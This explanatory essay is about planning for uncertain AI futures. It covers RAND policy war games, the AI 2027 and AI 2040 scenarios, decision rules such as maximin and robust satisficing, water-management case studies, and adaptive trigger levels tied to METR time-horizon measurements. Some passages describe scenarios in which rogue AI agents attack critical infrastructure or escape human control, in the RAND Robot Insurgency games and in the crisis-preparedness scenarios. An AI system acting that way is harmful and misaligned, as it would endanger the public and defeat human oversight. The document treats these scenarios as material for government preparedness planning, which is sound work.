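The shared assumption also overlooks the possibility that slow adoption might slow technical progress. On the slower path, investors lose confidence in 2027 and companies that raised money to build data centres get into financial trouble, yet AI still reaches expert level on schedule. A crash like that could cut the budgets that pay for better AI.

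Each group also worked on only one of the two paths. If the organisers divided the six groups evenly, only one group of seven or eight people covered each topic on each path. Nobody had to defend the same policy in both futures, which would have tested the labour ministry's training programme. The published description of the two paths includes no war between major powers and no AI that escapes control.

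### Crises in two turns

RAND's Infinite Potential games begin with an emergency. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. The effects of AGI could be so large, and are so uncertain in their details, that the US government will probably make policy in response to crises instead of legislating in advance, though it can still prepare for those crises.

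A game lasts two hours and usually has ten to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. In many games the players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, and they discuss what the government should do. Then the expert returns with news, usually bad, and they discuss it again. At the end they reconsider their first decisions. Notetakers record which questions the players argued about, and which powers and plans they wished they had. Girven, who works on the series, says its aim is to improve preparedness rather than to predict events.

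Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 games on economic and social disruption, using two scenarios called "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". The players came from three continents and had backgrounds in government, business, civil society and policy research. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players in nearly every game warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs much faster than retraining, unemployment benefits or job programmes could respond. They repeatedly worried that a few AI companies would become powerful enough to resist oversight. They also found no easy way out of a dilemma over China, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home and adopting it more slowly could mean falling behind.

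RAND invited the players to deal with an economic crisis caused by AGI, so their worry about job losses is unsurprising. Games record only what players believe. The agreement among twenty-six groups about unemployment is therefore evidence that informed people find the danger plausible, but they could all be wrong about what would happen.

Economists can use models to check some of these beliefs. The players expected income tax revenue to shrink just as demands on public spending rose. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total labour income is about the same as it would have been without AI, so revenue falls relative to the size of the economy but doesn't collapse. The players may still be right if the disruption is more severe. The game produced a hypothesis, and economists now have to work out how severe the disruption would need to be for revenue to shrink as the players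 expected.

The players' requests are more useful than their predictions. If a former official asks for a legal power that the government lacks, that gap exists today, whether or not AGI ever arrives. RAND recommends emergency payments that Congress authorises in advance, and government experts who can evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies' reports. It also recommends written plans for dealing with a dominant AI company, with steps ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention. Governments should try shorter working weeks, basic income, national service and more paid care work before a crisis leaves no time for debate.

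RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from the 26 games, and people then checked the result for accuracy and completeness. This method is good for finding what most groups had in common, but it may be worse for preserving an odd suggestion that only one group made, which might matter most when planning for an unfamiliar future.

In the first turn of the Robot Insurgency games, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players wanted to prepare for a wider military conflict if the attacker was China, but to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. A government can hardly do both. Players learn in the second turn that the attackers were AI agents out of anyone's control. They did find measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting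 critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

Other games in the series cover different emergencies. In Two Moonshots, the subject of the series' first report, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have built it already. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which a Chinese influence campaign exploits anger about AI and job losses. Players concluded that such propaganda works mainly on people who already distrust the government and AI companies. A separate RAND report covers 17 games held in Europe or based on European scenarios. The game counts in these reports can't simply be added together, because a different RAND report also covers 26 games, with partly overlapping dates, and it too includes Business and Civil Society.

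### A forecast, its grade and a plan

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. During 2027 its AI systems take over coding, then the rest of its research, and become superintelligent. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people. They meant the story as a forecast, unlike the British and IMF scenarios. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the writer Jasmine Sun that it was his best guess at what would actually happen.

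The *AI 2027* team didn't think 2027 was the most likely date by any wide margin. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by co-author Scott Alexander, suggests reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves about a one-in-five chance of something faster. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, said that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one contains specific hypotheses that people can examine.

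Those details allowed the group to check its own predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares 15 numerical predictions with events and concludes that progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, well short of the predicted 85. AI was also speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because the group had overestimated how much it was helping at the start.

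The takeoff in the story begins about 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted speed, it would begin after about 32 months, at the end of 2027. This date depends on the method of averaging. The 65 per cent comes from averaging categories of prediction. The median of the individual predictions is 84 per cent, partly because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. At 84 per cent, the takeoff would begin in the spring of 2027. The group prefers a later estimate for the whole takeoff, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it expects computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly.

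*AI 2027* deserves credit for publishing figures that others could check. But the grade covers only 2025, when runaway progress and ordinary progress would have looked much alike. A forecaster who expected no takeoff could also have predicted higher revenue and better coding software. No result from 2025 could test the distinctive claim of *AI 2027*, that research accelerates sharply once machines take it over.

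AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, introduces Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good choices, while every other country acts in its own interest and cheats when it can.

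Because neither side trusts the other, the agreement depends on counting computer chips. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They assume that China has hidden the other 1.5 per cent and is using them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with those chips. That is one reason the slowdown lasts about ten years rather than fifty. Another is that arms-control agreements tend to break down.

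Even this slowdown would be a sudden break for most institutions. According to a footnote in the plan, the world economy would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement found gaps in the plan. One objected that it takes for granted that American leaders will accept by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence, and that the US government will never take over the AI companies, although it would have strong political reasons to do so. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan would change if AI progressed at a different rate.

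Because the plan assumes a perfectly wise American government, it is more informative about failure than about success. If a deal broke down even under that assumption, real governments would have little reason to pursue it. A deal that holds in the story is weaker evidence, because real American negotiators would not be ideal. The plan also shows what would have to be ready first. For example, the equipment for monitoring the data centres would take one or two years to develop, and work on it could start without a treaty.

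### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Shell is the usual example of success, but it is one company, and nobody knows how it would have fared without Pierre Wack's scenario work. There is no good controlled study of whether scenarios lead governments or large companies to make better long-term decisions. Such a study would be hard to do because the outcomes take decades to appear, and organisations that use scenarios may be better managed anyway.

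Experiments on smaller questions are mildly encouraging. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, an improvement for people who start out overconfident. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning made management students less likely to change their choice when the same facts were presented differently. But students working on a case study have little at stake, and neither result shows that scenarios would help a finance minister choose a better tax.

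There is also evidence that scenario exercises can harm judgment. In *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2005) asked experts to work through possible futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. As they considered more detailed scenarios, they found more of them believable, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was stronger among flexible thinkers, who could imagine how almost anything might happen, even though they were the better forecasters in Tetlock's other tests.

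Adding up the probabilities would expose this mistake only if the scenarios exclude one another. The British scenarios are deliberately not mutually exclusive, since the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another. The British and IMF exercises avoided impossible totals on paper by leaving out probabilities, but an official could still come away convinced that the most vivid future is the most likely.

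Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, but people tend to find it more convincing. A story with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely if the previous ones have happened, has a 35 per cent chance of being entirely right. With twenty steps the chance is 12 per cent. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those who read about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations gave a probability about three times as high as those who read only about the break, although the break alone includes every case in which both happen.

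Readers of *AI 2027* could make this error, since someone who finds the invented company believable may come to believe the date too. Lifland's defence has some merit, because a government can't test a contingency plan against the statement that AI might cause trouble. A planner can use the detailed story to look for weaknesses in the plan, and estimate how likely trouble is from a much less specific claim, such as "AI research becomes fully automated before 2035".

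Role-play has a better record on the narrow question of what people in a conflict will decide. Green (2002), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations*, gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts. Those who acted out the parties' roles reached the real decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for game theorists and 28 per cent for people who simply made a judgment. So a game may show something about how a committee or a rival would behave. But Green's conflicts were between people, and his players negotiated with one another. In the Robot Insurgency games, the designers wrote the attack and the AI's behaviour in advance, so the games could at best help predict what officials would do.

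The exercises would do that better with more officials playing. The four Robot Insurgency games had 50 players in total. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or who had shown an interest in it. That is a reasonable way to find well-informed players, but it leaves out cabinet secretaries who have never thought about AI but would help make the decisions in a real crisis. Smith and colleagues list donors who fund work on AI risk, and say that donors have no influence over RAND's findings.

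The exercises are not independent of one another either. RAND's president gave the keynote speech at the IMF's *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the closed exercise the next day included people from RAND and Google DeepMind. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank whose five scenarios include one in which AI stops improving, got informal feedback from the *AI 2027* team. People's views on AI's future affect their short-term expectations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on the 2025 tests. If several exercises warn of the same danger, some of the agreement comes from asking similar people.

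Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games over four years and conclude that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial. That is a large number of games, but the conclusions come from the experience of the people who ran them. A stricter test would randomly vary one fact between groups, for example by telling half of them that a rival is two years behind and the other half that it is two months behind. If the first half cooperated more, that would be evidence about how the fact affects decisions, even if every player shared the same general outlook.

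An exercise can also correctly identify a weakness and still change very little. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic, and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient. The exercise led officials to draft emergency powers that later went into the Coronavirus Act, but much of the other follow-up work was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived. The official COVID-19 inquiry (2024) also found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had tested their plans in detail, but they had assumed the pandemic would be influenza and thought too little about how to stop a new virus from spreading.

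## How can a policy be chosen without trusted probabilities?

A government that tests its policies against several AI futures is less likely to repeat Britain's mistake of preparing only for influenza. But usually no policy is best in all the futures, and the people who have to choose don't agree on the odds. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing anyway.

### Four rules and an invented table

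Suppose a government has to decide how to support people's incomes over the next fifteen years. It can keep its modest, temporary benefits. It can pass a law now that automatically raises payments and extends them to more people as employment falls. Or it can immediately start paying every adult a full basic income. The table gives each policy an invented score out of 100 in each of three futures.

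| Policy | Modest change | Extreme change | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Automatic support | 85 | 60 | 75 |
| Basic income now | 60 | 75 | 30 |

The present policy works well while most people have jobs and fails badly if they lose them. A basic income suits extreme change but is a very expensive mistake if AI progress stalls. Automatic support does slightly worse than the present policy when little changes, because it costs money to keep ready, and worse than a basic income under extreme change, because its payments lag behind the job losses.

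To maximize expected value, the government multiplies each of a policy's scores by the probability of that future, adds up the results, and picks the policy with the highest total. Under maximin, it ignores probabilities and picks the policy whose worst score is highest. Under minimax regret, it picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any available policy gets there. In extreme change, the present policy scores 10 and a basic income scores 75, so the present policy's regret is 65. Under robust satisficing, the government decides what score is good enough and picks the policy that reaches it in the most futures.

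| Measure | Present policy | Automatic support | Basic income now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value if all three futures are equally likely | 60 | 73 | 55 |
| Worst score | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Maximum regret (lower is better) | 65 | 15 | 50 |
| Futures with a score of at least 50 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Automatic support wins under all four rules, although it isn't the best policy in any of the three futures. The scores are invented, and different ones could produce another winner, so this result isn't evidence about real income support. The rules can also disagree. If the government requires a score of 80 instead of 50, the present policy is good enough in two futures and automatic support in only one. And a policy that scored 61 in every future would beat automatic support under maximin, even though it would score 24 points lower in modest change, 14 lower in stalled progress, and only one point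 higher in extreme change. Maximin makes more sense when the worst case is a catastrophe, which is why people invoke it in arguments about precaution.

### How rough can a probability be?

Expected value seems to require exactly the numbers that nobody has, but a rough range is often enough. Let p be the probability of extreme change, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected scores are:

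- present policy: 85 − 75p
- automatic support: 80 − 20p
- basic income now: 45 + 30p

Automatic support beats the present policy if the chance of extreme change, p, is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and beats a basic income if p is below 70 per cent. On these scores, two officials who put p at 15 and 60 per cent should both choose automatic support. How they divide the remaining probability between modest change and stalled progress hardly matters, because the lower limit stays at about 9 per cent and the upper limit only moves between 62.5 and 75 per cent.

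An official who thinks the chance is 5 per cent should prefer the present policy, but she loses little by agreeing to her colleagues' choice of automatic support, which by her own odds would score only about 2 points less. If she persuades them to keep the present policy and 30 per cent would have been a better estimate, it scores 11.5 points less than automatic support.

The choice is much more sensitive to some of the scores. Automatic support scores 60 in extreme change only if the payments scale up, and America's unemployment system made many errors when the pandemic overloaded it. If a similar failure cut the score from 60 to 20, a basic income would do best on both worst score and regret. Automatic support would then have the highest expected value only if p was between about 33 and 39 per cent. So a government might learn more from a trial run of its payment system than from another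 survey of AI forecasters.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND analysts applied this kind of reasoning to a 2007 debate in the US Congress. Congress was deciding whether to renew a law under which the federal government covers part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Nobody could say how likely such attacks were, so the analysts ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors to find out when the law would save taxpayers money. The two most important factors were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would choose to pay afterwards.

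The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners, and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. With almost any other assumption about Congress, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the law. Lempert and his co-authors say that the analysis contributed a lot to the debate, but they are not neutral judges because they developed the method.

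### Robust decision making

Three futures are too few for most real decisions. In robust decision making, the method behind the insurance study, a computer combines different assumptions into hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, without first trying to agree on which are likely.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, worked through the whole method with RAND. Its 2005 plan relied on 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. The agency and the analysts first framed the choice by setting out the agency's goals, the actions open to it, the things it couldn't know, and a computer model connecting them. They counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20 per cent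 above the original estimate.

They then ran the plan through 200 futures with different climates, import prices and rates of progress on recycling, and it failed in about 120. A statistical search of the failures found that only three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: at least 10 per cent less rain, at least 3 per cent less rainwater reaching the aquifers, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water.

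The agency used this result to revise the plan and test it again. In the new version, it would take the same first steps but check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap grew too large. This cut the number of failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years cut it to 25, and the agency chose that version. A longer list of early measures would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

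These results come from a model, and the decades the plan covers are not over. But the agency learned which combination of events to worry about and could compare the difficulty of each extra measure with the protection it added.

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people. The operating rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026, and scientists don't agree on the odds of different future flows. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, describes in *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) how it tested options for new rules. It combined 400 sequences of river flow with three sets of starting reservoir levels to test each option in 1,200 futures, all running from 2027 to 2060. An option's robustness is the percentage of those futures in which it meets a goal, such as keeping the surface of Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month.

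The bureau also searched for the conditions that cause failure. Under an option called Supply Driven, Lake Powell is likely to drop below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. A repeat of the recent past would be enough to make the option fail, so the problem is clear without estimating a probability. In Sentinel Colorado, the climate researcher Brad Udall proposes raising the option's largest cut in water deliveries from 2.1 million acre-feet to 3 or 4 million, which he says would make it perform much like the stronger options.

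The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (July 2026) recommended a ten-year framework with new operating rules about every two years and cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet. It warned that even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs in the driest futures.

Supporters of robust decision making hope that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan. According to Lempert and colleagues, people in the Inland Empire did, including customers who doubted climate change. But the seven Colorado River states had no long-term deal after years of talks, so the federal government imposed its framework on 21 August 2026. It cut Arizona's allotment of river water for 2027 and 2028 by 27 per cent, Nevada's by 17 per cent and California's by 10 per cent. Nevada sued three days later, as reported in National Law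 Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*. People can know which futures would drain a reservoir and still disagree about whose water to cut, and a plan to tax AI profits would start similar fights over who should pay.

The search for failure conditions also works on a very simple model of income support, such as the earlier unemployment scheme that pays half the average wage out of a levy on wages. At an unemployment rate of u, the levy is 0.5 × u/(1 − u) of wages. If voters will accept a levy of up to 10 per cent, the scheme fails once unemployment passes about 17 per cent. It would therefore survive the 11.9 per cent unemployment in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

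A revised scheme could spread the cost over all income, with the same 10 per cent limit. If workers receive 60 per cent of national income, this scheme fails at 25 per cent unemployment instead of 17. If their share drops to 45 per cent, it fails at about 31 per cent, because more of the cost falls on capital income. The revised scheme can therefore withstand more unemployment as income shifts away from workers, which is when people would need it most.

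### Preparing for AI crises

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note these exclusions in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), which applies the principles of robust decision making to AI emergencies. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, rather than which crisis is most likely.

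A capability here is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. The team collected just under 30 scenarios about AI that escapes control, AI that concentrates power, and AI used in biological or cyber attacks. Within each class, they varied three either-or features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They did this to keep a familiar threat from crowding out the others. Terrorism was the subject of 12 of the 15 scenarios used for an earlier American list of emergency capabilities.

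For each scenario, the team judged whether a capability would help and by how much, what damage using it might do, whether anything could replace it, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. They then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects. Another counts only those in which it changes the course of the crisis, and a third covers only threats to human existence.

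Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. But under the rule that counts only decisive effects, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for cutting off deployed systems. The team also judged that a government would have to prepare all but one of the capabilities in advance. Some scenarios in which AI escapes control required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so having half of them might help a government little more than having none.

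Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if their rankings hold up, a government could start preparing before it has settled its attitude to risk, but it is too early to rely on that conclusion. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and say the rankings are tentative. Four of the five rules also require a capability to be at least partly effective, and the fifth applies a stricter version of the same test, so some agreement among the rules was likely from the start. Their recommendation to decide in advance which institution will lead the response to each kind of crisis is still worth following, because it requires few resources.

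### The case for "good enough"

Robust decision making is too young to have a track record on policies that take decades to play out. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) therefore examine in *Tough enough?* whether robust satisficing makes sense in theory. The philosopher John Broome advises climate policymakers to guess the probabilities as well as they can and then maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that a policy that is best on one guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well.

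A government without trusted probabilities can treat its choice of policy as a committee decision, in which each member holds one of the sets of probabilities that the evidence allows. If it acts on its best guess, it listens to only one member. If it judges each policy by its lowest expected value, it listens only to the member most pessimistic about that policy. Under robust satisficing, each member approves every policy that she expects to do well enough, and the policy with the most approvals wins, which political scientists call approval voting.

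The members could instead each vote for their favourite policy, but similar policies can then split the vote. Suppose 60 per cent of members prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy, and 40 per cent prefer the tax without one. If someone adds another version with a more generous subsidy, the 60 per cent may split into 30 and 30, and the tax without a subsidy wins. Under approval voting, most members who approved one version with a subsidy would approve the other too. Vote splitting matters a lot in planning because an official can divide any policy into as many versions as she likes.

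The same argument counts against a common practice in robust decision making, defining "good enough" as low regret. If the government accepts a regret of up to 15 in the invented table, automatic support passes in all three futures and the present policy passes in two. If someone then proposes a reckless policy that scores 80 in extreme change and zero in the other futures, automatic support's regret in extreme change rises from 15 to 20. It now passes in only two futures and ties with the present policy. The reckless proposal changes the result without changing either policy's score, which can't happen with a fixed pass mark of 50.

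Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed pass mark for another reason. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every policy would have a regret of zero, yet the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

A pass mark can also let through a policy that is worse in every future than some other policy. They suggest treating the pass mark as a minimum and using other grounds to choose among the policies that meet it. They don't think this settles the matter, since some voting methods need no pass mark and might be better.

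### Are the probabilities only hidden?

Choosing the policy that succeeds in the most futures requires counting futures, and the count depends on how the government divides them up. Suppose it replaces extreme change in the table with ten versions of it, some with robots and some without, some early and some late, all with the same scores as the original. With a pass mark of 50, the present policy now succeeds in 2 futures out of 12 instead of 2 out of 3, while a basic income succeeds in 11 out of 12. The counts have changed only because the government described one future in more detail.

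Counting every future once implicitly treats them all as equally likely, as Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged about their own measure of robustness in 1972. A critic can therefore object that planners who count this way are still assuming probabilities, even if they decline to estimate them.

Mogensen and Thorstad have a partial reply, which works only when the committee members stand for different sets of probabilities. If the evidence is too thin to support any exact figure, no member has the correct probabilities, so counting approvals is not the same as estimating which member is right. The reply fails if one member is right and the government doesn't know which. An official who thinks the correct chance of extreme change is equally likely to be 10 or 40 per cent is in effect using 25 per cent. Writers on robust decision making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests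 that correct ones exist.

The reply also doesn't cover a count of futures, because exactly one future will happen. The Inland Empire and Colorado studies both count futures, and the two philosophers admit that the objection is harder to avoid there. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar admission about their crisis scenarios. If planners don't assign weights, the mix of scenarios in the collection determines them.

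Automatic support scores at least 50 in all three futures, so no weighting of the futures could put another policy ahead of it at that pass mark. Weights matter when every policy fails in at least one future. On the Colorado, an option's robustness percentage depends on how many dry sequences the analysts included. The Bureau of Reclamation stresses that this number has much less effect on the finding that an option probably fails in a ten-year drought below 11.9 million acre-feet. Planners who distrust probabilities should therefore rely more on descriptions of when a policy fails than on the percentage of futures in which it succeeds.

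### A future missing from the table

Even a set of 1,200 futures may be inadequate if it omits important ones. Some experts quoted in Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) thought the flow estimates didn't account enough for water scarcity caused by climate change.

The problem is worse for a sudden break from the past. Robalino and Lempert's early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, published in 2000, used 1,611 futures. The researchers kept only futures that fitted the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, and allowed no technology to spread faster than the fastest on record. These limits were sensible for energy policy, but in a study of AI they could exclude a singularity before any simulation was run. River modelers can also assume that water will behave in 2060 as it does now, but a singularity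 might change how people and firms behave.

The invented table also omits a future in which the state can't raise the money to pay transfers. This could happen if most profits went to foreign companies, or to a domestic company too powerful to tax. Suppose all three policies score 5 in that future. Under maximin they then tie, because they all have the same worst score. Automatic support still wins under the other three rules, because the new column affects all the policies equally. Its maximum regret is still only 15, which looks reassuring even though people in that future would have almost nothing to live on.

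Another policy might do better in this new future, such as giving citizens company shares to own outright while the state can still afford it. If that policy scored 40 in the new future and was never the best in the others, automatic support's maximum regret would rise from 15 to 35. But the government would discover this only if someone had thought of both the future and the policy. A careful planner could add this future to the table because it is easy to describe, but nobody can add an outcome that no one has thought of yet.

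## How can a plan be made to change as evidence arrives?

A government that can't list every possible future can still plan to change course. Under an adaptive plan, it immediately takes the actions that would be useful in most futures and prepares others in case they are needed. It also decides in advance which observable conditions, called triggers, will set off the prepared actions, and it avoids decisions that would close off options it may need later.

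### Plans with a sell-by date

One detailed version of the method comes from Dutch water planning. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) start by defining success in measurable terms, such as no floods and a water shortage no more than once in ten years. Planners then estimate each possible action's sell-by date, which is when it will stop meeting those targets. The date depends on the scenario, so they might estimate 50 years on average, with a range of 40 to 60. They need only a rough estimate to know when the next action has to be ready.

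The planners draw the actions on a chart like a metro map, with each action as a line and each sell-by date as a station where they have to switch to another line. In one illustrative map, the present policy starts missing its targets after four years. Two of the replacements would meet the targets for the rest of the century. Another would last only about five years, and a fourth would last the century in all but one scenario. The fourth might still be the best choice if it is cheap, provided the government watches for the bad scenario and can still switch.

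Drawing the map also helps planners notice when one decision rules out another. The IJsselmeer is a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water and drains into the sea. As the sea rises, the government could raise the lake and its dikes, so that water still flows out by gravity, or keep the lake at its present level and install large pumps. Both would protect against floods, but a higher lake would also store more water for dry summers, which the government would give up by choosing the pumps. The present system should meet its targets for about 30 years, and small improvements could add another ten, so the government has some time before it must choose.

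Haasnoot and colleagues call this a first, tentative test with many simplifications. They also cite an older warning that following a single plan over time can't prove that a planning method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel. The Netherlands can't make that comparison because it can follow only one plan at a time.

### London's flood defences

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has followed an adaptive plan for the Thames Estuary since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, keeps out storm tides, but the agency expects it to stop giving enough protection around 2070. According to the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, officials will choose among seven options by 2040, from improving the present barrier to building a new one with locks. Until they choose, they need rights to the land for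 all the options, because demand for land along the estuary is high and planning takes years.

Meanwhile, the agency and its partners are raising the river walls in stages. They have fixed the height of each stage but not the date, so if the sea rises faster than expected, the same walls will be due sooner. This approach is good for any adaptive plan because officials don't need to redesign the response when the forecast changes.

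The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. The first full update brought forward the deadline for raising walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* attributes the earlier deadline for that choice to the time needed for planning and approval. Over the decade, the agency also learned that its own response would be slower than it had assumed, and it now allows 10 to 15 years for planning the downstream walls instead of five.

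Even 2040 may be too late. *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* (Rosanes, August 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which senior agency officials said London might need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060. Building it could take up to 30 years. If it takes that long, work should have started between 2020 and 2030. The barrier is wearing out faster because the agency has closed it more often than expected. Brand and Haigh, who modelled future closures, estimate that an average of more than about 50 a year would leave too little time for maintenance. The agency's published plan still gives 2070, and the officials could be wrong. But even a patient agency with good data on a slow hazard may have misjudged when to act by a decade or more.

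### When the indicator doubles every four months

The Dutch study assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady rate. At a steady rate, half the time is still left when an indicator is halfway to the dangerous level. If the indicator instead doubles every four months, only four months are left at that point.

If a response takes L months to build and the indicator doubles every D months, the indicator will double L/D times while the government is building. The trigger therefore has to be set at 2^(−L/D) of the dangerous level. For a 24-month response, a four-month doubling time allows six doublings, so the trigger has to be set at 1/64 of the dangerous level, compared with about 1/11 for a seven-month doubling time.

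| Time needed to respond | Trigger level, 4-month doubling | Trigger level, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 6 months | 35% | 55% |
| 1 month | 84% | 91% |

Reviews also have to be more frequent than the Thames plan's, which happen every five years. An indicator that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold in that time.

Early triggers cause more false alarms. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance, after each doubling, that the trend will continue through the next one. A trigger set at 1/64 of the dangerous level is right only if the trend continues for six more doublings, which has a 53 per cent chance. A trigger at 35 per cent of that level would be right about 85 per cent of the time, but it would leave only six months to act, too little for a government that needs 24 months to pass a law.

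The amount of notice also depends on the doubling time planners assume. If they set the trigger for seven months and the indicator actually doubles every four, they get less than 14 months' notice and finish ten months late. If they assume four months and it actually takes seven, they get 42 months' notice and finish a year and a half early. Finishing early has drawbacks, but it is usually the better error when a government can cancel the response cheaply.

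If progress is accelerating, there may be no trigger level that is early enough. At the feedback strength Chan and colleagues estimate, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, all the later doublings together, however many there are, take less than 17 months. A government that needs 24 months would have to start on other evidence, before the doublings became that fast.

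The best solution is to shorten the time a response takes. Most of the 24 months might be spent passing a law, writing software and training staff, which costs little compared with the payments or restrictions themselves. If a government does that work now, the payments or restrictions may take only a month to start. It can then wait until the indicator reaches 84 per cent of the dangerous level, when a false alarm is much less likely. Waiting also gives the government better evidence.

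### Can anyone read the indicators?

The four- and seven-month doubling times come from real measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019 and about three months since 2024. Later estimates, including one by Anthropic, are around four months.

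In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are long enough.

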